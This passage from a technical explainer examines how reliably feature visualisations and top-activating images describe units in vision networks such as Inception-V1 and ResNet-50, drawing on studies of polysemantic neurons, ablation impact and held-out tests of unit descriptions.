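This example depends on the limits on pixel values. Geirhos and colleagues note that without these limits, or with a suitable regulariser, the image that maximises a weighted sum can reveal the weights. That is why Erhan's fixed norm gives such a clear result for first-layer units.

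### How far the result reaches

The theorems are worst-case results, so they show that misleading units exist, but not how often training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, but point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could plausibly produce. The error also extends beyond a single input, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ by 0.5 on average over the interval.

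People do better than chance at predicting activations from synthetic images. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because a viewer's expectations may happen to suit the units that ordinary training produces, even though they would fail on other units. But a viewer can't tell from the pictures alone which kind of unit they came from.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that their reasoning extends to top-k images, since two functions can share their ten highest points and still differ nearby. That is true, but k images with their scores supply more than one extreme point. If one unit computes $x$ and another computes $x^9$ on the 1,000 inputs 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, they share the same top ten inputs, but the tenth score is 0.991 for $x$ and 0.92 for $x^9$. Printing the scores beside the images would therefore distinguish the two units. A dataset search also scores all the other images,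 which narrows the possibilities much further.

The theorems suggest that units closer to linear should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 Inception-V1 units with data on people's accuracy. They started gradient ascent from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. People were more accurate on units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search (rank correlation −0.36). The relation was weaker with later steps included, and a second measure, the path's distance from a straight line, showed no relation to accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

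### Do networks process synthetic images like photographs?

The theorems apply to all possible networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary, unmodified Inception-V1. They reasoned that if a synthetic image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons as photographs of cats do. They used class neurons in the last layer because each should respond to a known class.

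For each layer, they compared two images by ranking all the activations that each image produced and correlating the ranks. The correlation is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. This number is hard to interpret alone, so they set two reference levels: the similarity between photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{same}}$, and between photographs of different classes, $s_{\text{diff}}$. The similarity between synthetic images and photographs of their class, $s_{\text{syn}}$, then becomes

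$$\frac{s_{\text{syn}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

For example, if the two reference levels are 0.30 and 0.20 and a synthetic image scores 0.22, the result is 0.2. A result of 1 means that the image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

They estimated that comparing all the images would take about 1,800 years, so they chose ten random classes, made ten synthetic images for each and compared a sample of the pairs. The similarity value was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthetic cat image had about as little in common with cat photographs as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. It rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

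Synthetic images might do badly only because they are unlike anything in the training data. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the reference levels with two other collections of photographs, one of which, NINCO, contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than synthetic images were to ImageNet photographs. So a moderate shift away from the training data doesn't explain the result, though synthetic images may be further from that data than NINCO is.

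Geirhos and colleagues go somewhat beyond their evidence when they conclude that these visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their comparison covers every cell of every activation map, so it depends on an image's layout as well as its content. Synthetic images have repeated patterns, so their layout differs from that of most photographs. Comparing each channel's score S instead of its whole map would show how much of the difference comes from layout. The test also covered only one network, one visualisation method and neurons in the last layer. Still, low similarity in the middle layers is a problem for a method that people use to explain object parts and textures.

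Passing the check wouldn't prove that an image is a reliable explanation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every cow stands on grass and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass, because the network would process it much like the photographs, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. Top-k images can mislead in the same way, and they pass automatically because they are photographs.

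Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone with access to a model can alter its visualisations while its outputs barely change, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on these images alone.

### Units with several meanings

Some units respond to several unrelated patterns, rather than to one kind of pattern in varying degrees. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls these polysemantic neurons. Its example is the Inception-V1 unit for which the diversity term produced cats, foxes and cars, which the paper describes as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

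The synthetic images contain clearly drawn whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the unit responds to a subtle feature shared by cats and cars, such as two round shapes side by side. They think such units arise from superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons so that it can store more features than it has neurons. This makes the network harder to analyse. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

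A top-k list can easily miss one of a unit's meanings. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 cat photographs and 10,000 car photographs, and the unit's scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for cats and −1 for cars. The table shows how many photographs of each kind to expect above two thresholds.

| Score above | Cats | Cars | Share of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
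| 0 | 5,000 | 1,587 | 24% |
| 3.1 | 9.7 | 0.2 | 2% |

About a quarter of the photographs that score above average for a cat are of cars, but a top-ten list will most likely contain no cars. Although the difference between the groups is modest, it almost entirely determines which group the highest-scoring photographs come from.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations of channel 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 come from snow and skiing, while many of its lower ones come from dogs. Programs that describe units from their top images reported only the snow. Channel 140 responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different levels of activation, so a description based on its top images would be correct but too narrow.

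One response is to stop treating the channel as the unit of analysis. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of Inception-V1. Earlier researchers had been unable to categorise one neuron, which the autoencoders split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripe patterns. Another neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both orientations. This mixed feature became weaker when Gorton made the autoencoder sparser. Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't claim to show how common such splits are.

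### How much the top images contribute

Even if a channel has only one meaning, its top images may account for little of what it does in the network. Oikarinen and Weng measured this by ablating ResNet-50's channels one at a time, replacing each channel's activations with zeros. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they combined the changes in accuracy and in loss into one number, the impact $I(x)$. They then ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top fraction $\beta$:

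$$T(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{x\,\text{in top}\,\beta}|I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all}\,x}|I(x)|}.$$

If every image mattered equally, $T(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. These are the averages:

| Top images | Share of the dataset | Share of impact, all channels | First layer | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
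| 5,000 | 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

Each of the top 15 images has almost nine times the impact of an average image, but together they account for about a quarter of one percent of the total. The ranking makes little difference in the first layer.

The measure probably understates the importance of strong activations somewhat. It adds up absolute changes, so tiny effects on thousands of ordinary images count even when they help on some and hurt on others. But the gap is so large that this is unlikely to change the conclusion for a list of ten or fifteen images.

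Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) approached the same question in *Curve Detectors* by studying the activations of 3b:379, a neuron in Inception-V1 that detects curves of one orientation. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and when it fires, its activations follow an exponential distribution, so strong ones are very rare. To weigh the different activation levels, the researchers multiplied each activation by how often it occurs.

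The exponential distribution makes this easy to calculate. Let $u$ be a threshold divided by the mean activation when the neuron fires. A share $e^{-u}$ of these activations lies above the threshold, and they contribute

$$(1+u)\,e^{-u}\quad\text{of the sum of activations},\qquad \Big(1+u+\frac{u^2}{2}\Big)e^{-u}\quad\text{of the sum of squares}.$$

| Strongest activations | Share of the sum | Share of the sum of squares |
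|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 33% | 60% |
| Top 1% | 5.6% | 16% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |

The next layer receives the activations themselves, so a score based on their squares, such as S, gives the strongest responses more weight than they have in the sum that the network passes on.

To find out what the neuron responds to at each level of activation, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. Clear and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the neuron's contribution by this measure. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. When they visualised what had excited the neuron, they found faint curves in many of the images labelled as unrelated, which is some evidence for labelling errors. But 45% is a large share to attribute to errors and noise, and the researchers who did so already believed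 that the neuron detected curves.

### Looking at the whole range

The simplest safeguard is to look at more than the top-activating images. Gorton's method is to divide the range from 0 to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and display random images from each.

For 3b:379, such a display is reassuring because the images lose the pattern gradually. The strongest activations come from clear curves, and weak ones from curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Images near zero mostly show straight lines, and the most negative pre-activations come from curves that point in quite different directions. For ResNet-50's channel 136, dogs would appear in the lower rows. This kind of display is also a better way to find a second meaning than increasing k.

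Equal intervals of the score contain very different numbers of images, so it helps to print the number beside each row. Dividing the range of $\sqrt S$ is much more useful here than dividing the range of $S$, because it spreads the images more evenly across the rows. Suppose that $\sqrt S$ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a highest value of 12. The lowest of ten equal intervals then contains 70% of the images. With $S$ itself, which ranges from 0 to 144, the lowest interval contains 98%, leaving 2% for the other nine rows.

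Ranking the images under a second score, such as the maximum or the mean, is also worthwhile and takes almost no extra computation, because the search already produces the activation maps. If the two top-ten lists share eight or nine images, the choice of score makes little difference. If they share one or two, the channel may respond both to small, clear patterns and to textures that cover the whole image, and a description should account for both lists.

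### Testing a description on new images

A description that comes from a set of images will usually fit those images, so the test needs different ones. Oikarinen and Weng divided ImageNet's validation images into 70% for writing descriptions, 10% for adjusting settings and 20% for testing. They describe a unit as a weighted list of concepts $c_i$ and predict its activation on a new image from

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x),$$

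where $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the image contains the concept. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates these probabilities. To write the descriptions, they used either ImageNet's labels or a different SigLIP model, because a model that tests its own descriptions could repeat its own misunderstandings. Then they correlated the predictions with the real activations on the 10,000 test images.

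The paper compares its descriptions with those of three earlier programs, which all concentrate on the highest activations. MILAN, for example, uses a unit's top 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. The last column shows the results of the same test with predictions from CLIP instead of SigLIP.

| Description of ResNet-50's last-block channels | Correlation, SigLIP | Correlation, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
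| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Weighted concepts, from labels | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Weighted concepts, from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Descriptions based on the top images predict very little about how strongly a unit responds to a random image. Weighted concepts do better, but possibly in part because they are longer, with more than four concepts on average, while the earlier programs give a single description. The best correlation, 0.38, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many units have no short description, although better descriptions and a better predictor would also help.

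A person can run a small version of this test by writing down a description, predicting which of a hundred held-out images will score high, and only then looking at the scores. The images should come from the whole range of scores.

Random photographs rarely show a pattern without the things that usually accompany it, so it also helps to make test images. Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, and someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues drew plain curves without clocks, and the best of them raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. They also drew sharp angles, which excited the neuron less the further they were from a smooth curve. The drawings showed, as the photographs had not, that barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the activation by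 several standard deviations. A test of this kind needs many variants of each drawing, since any one may give an unusually high or low result.
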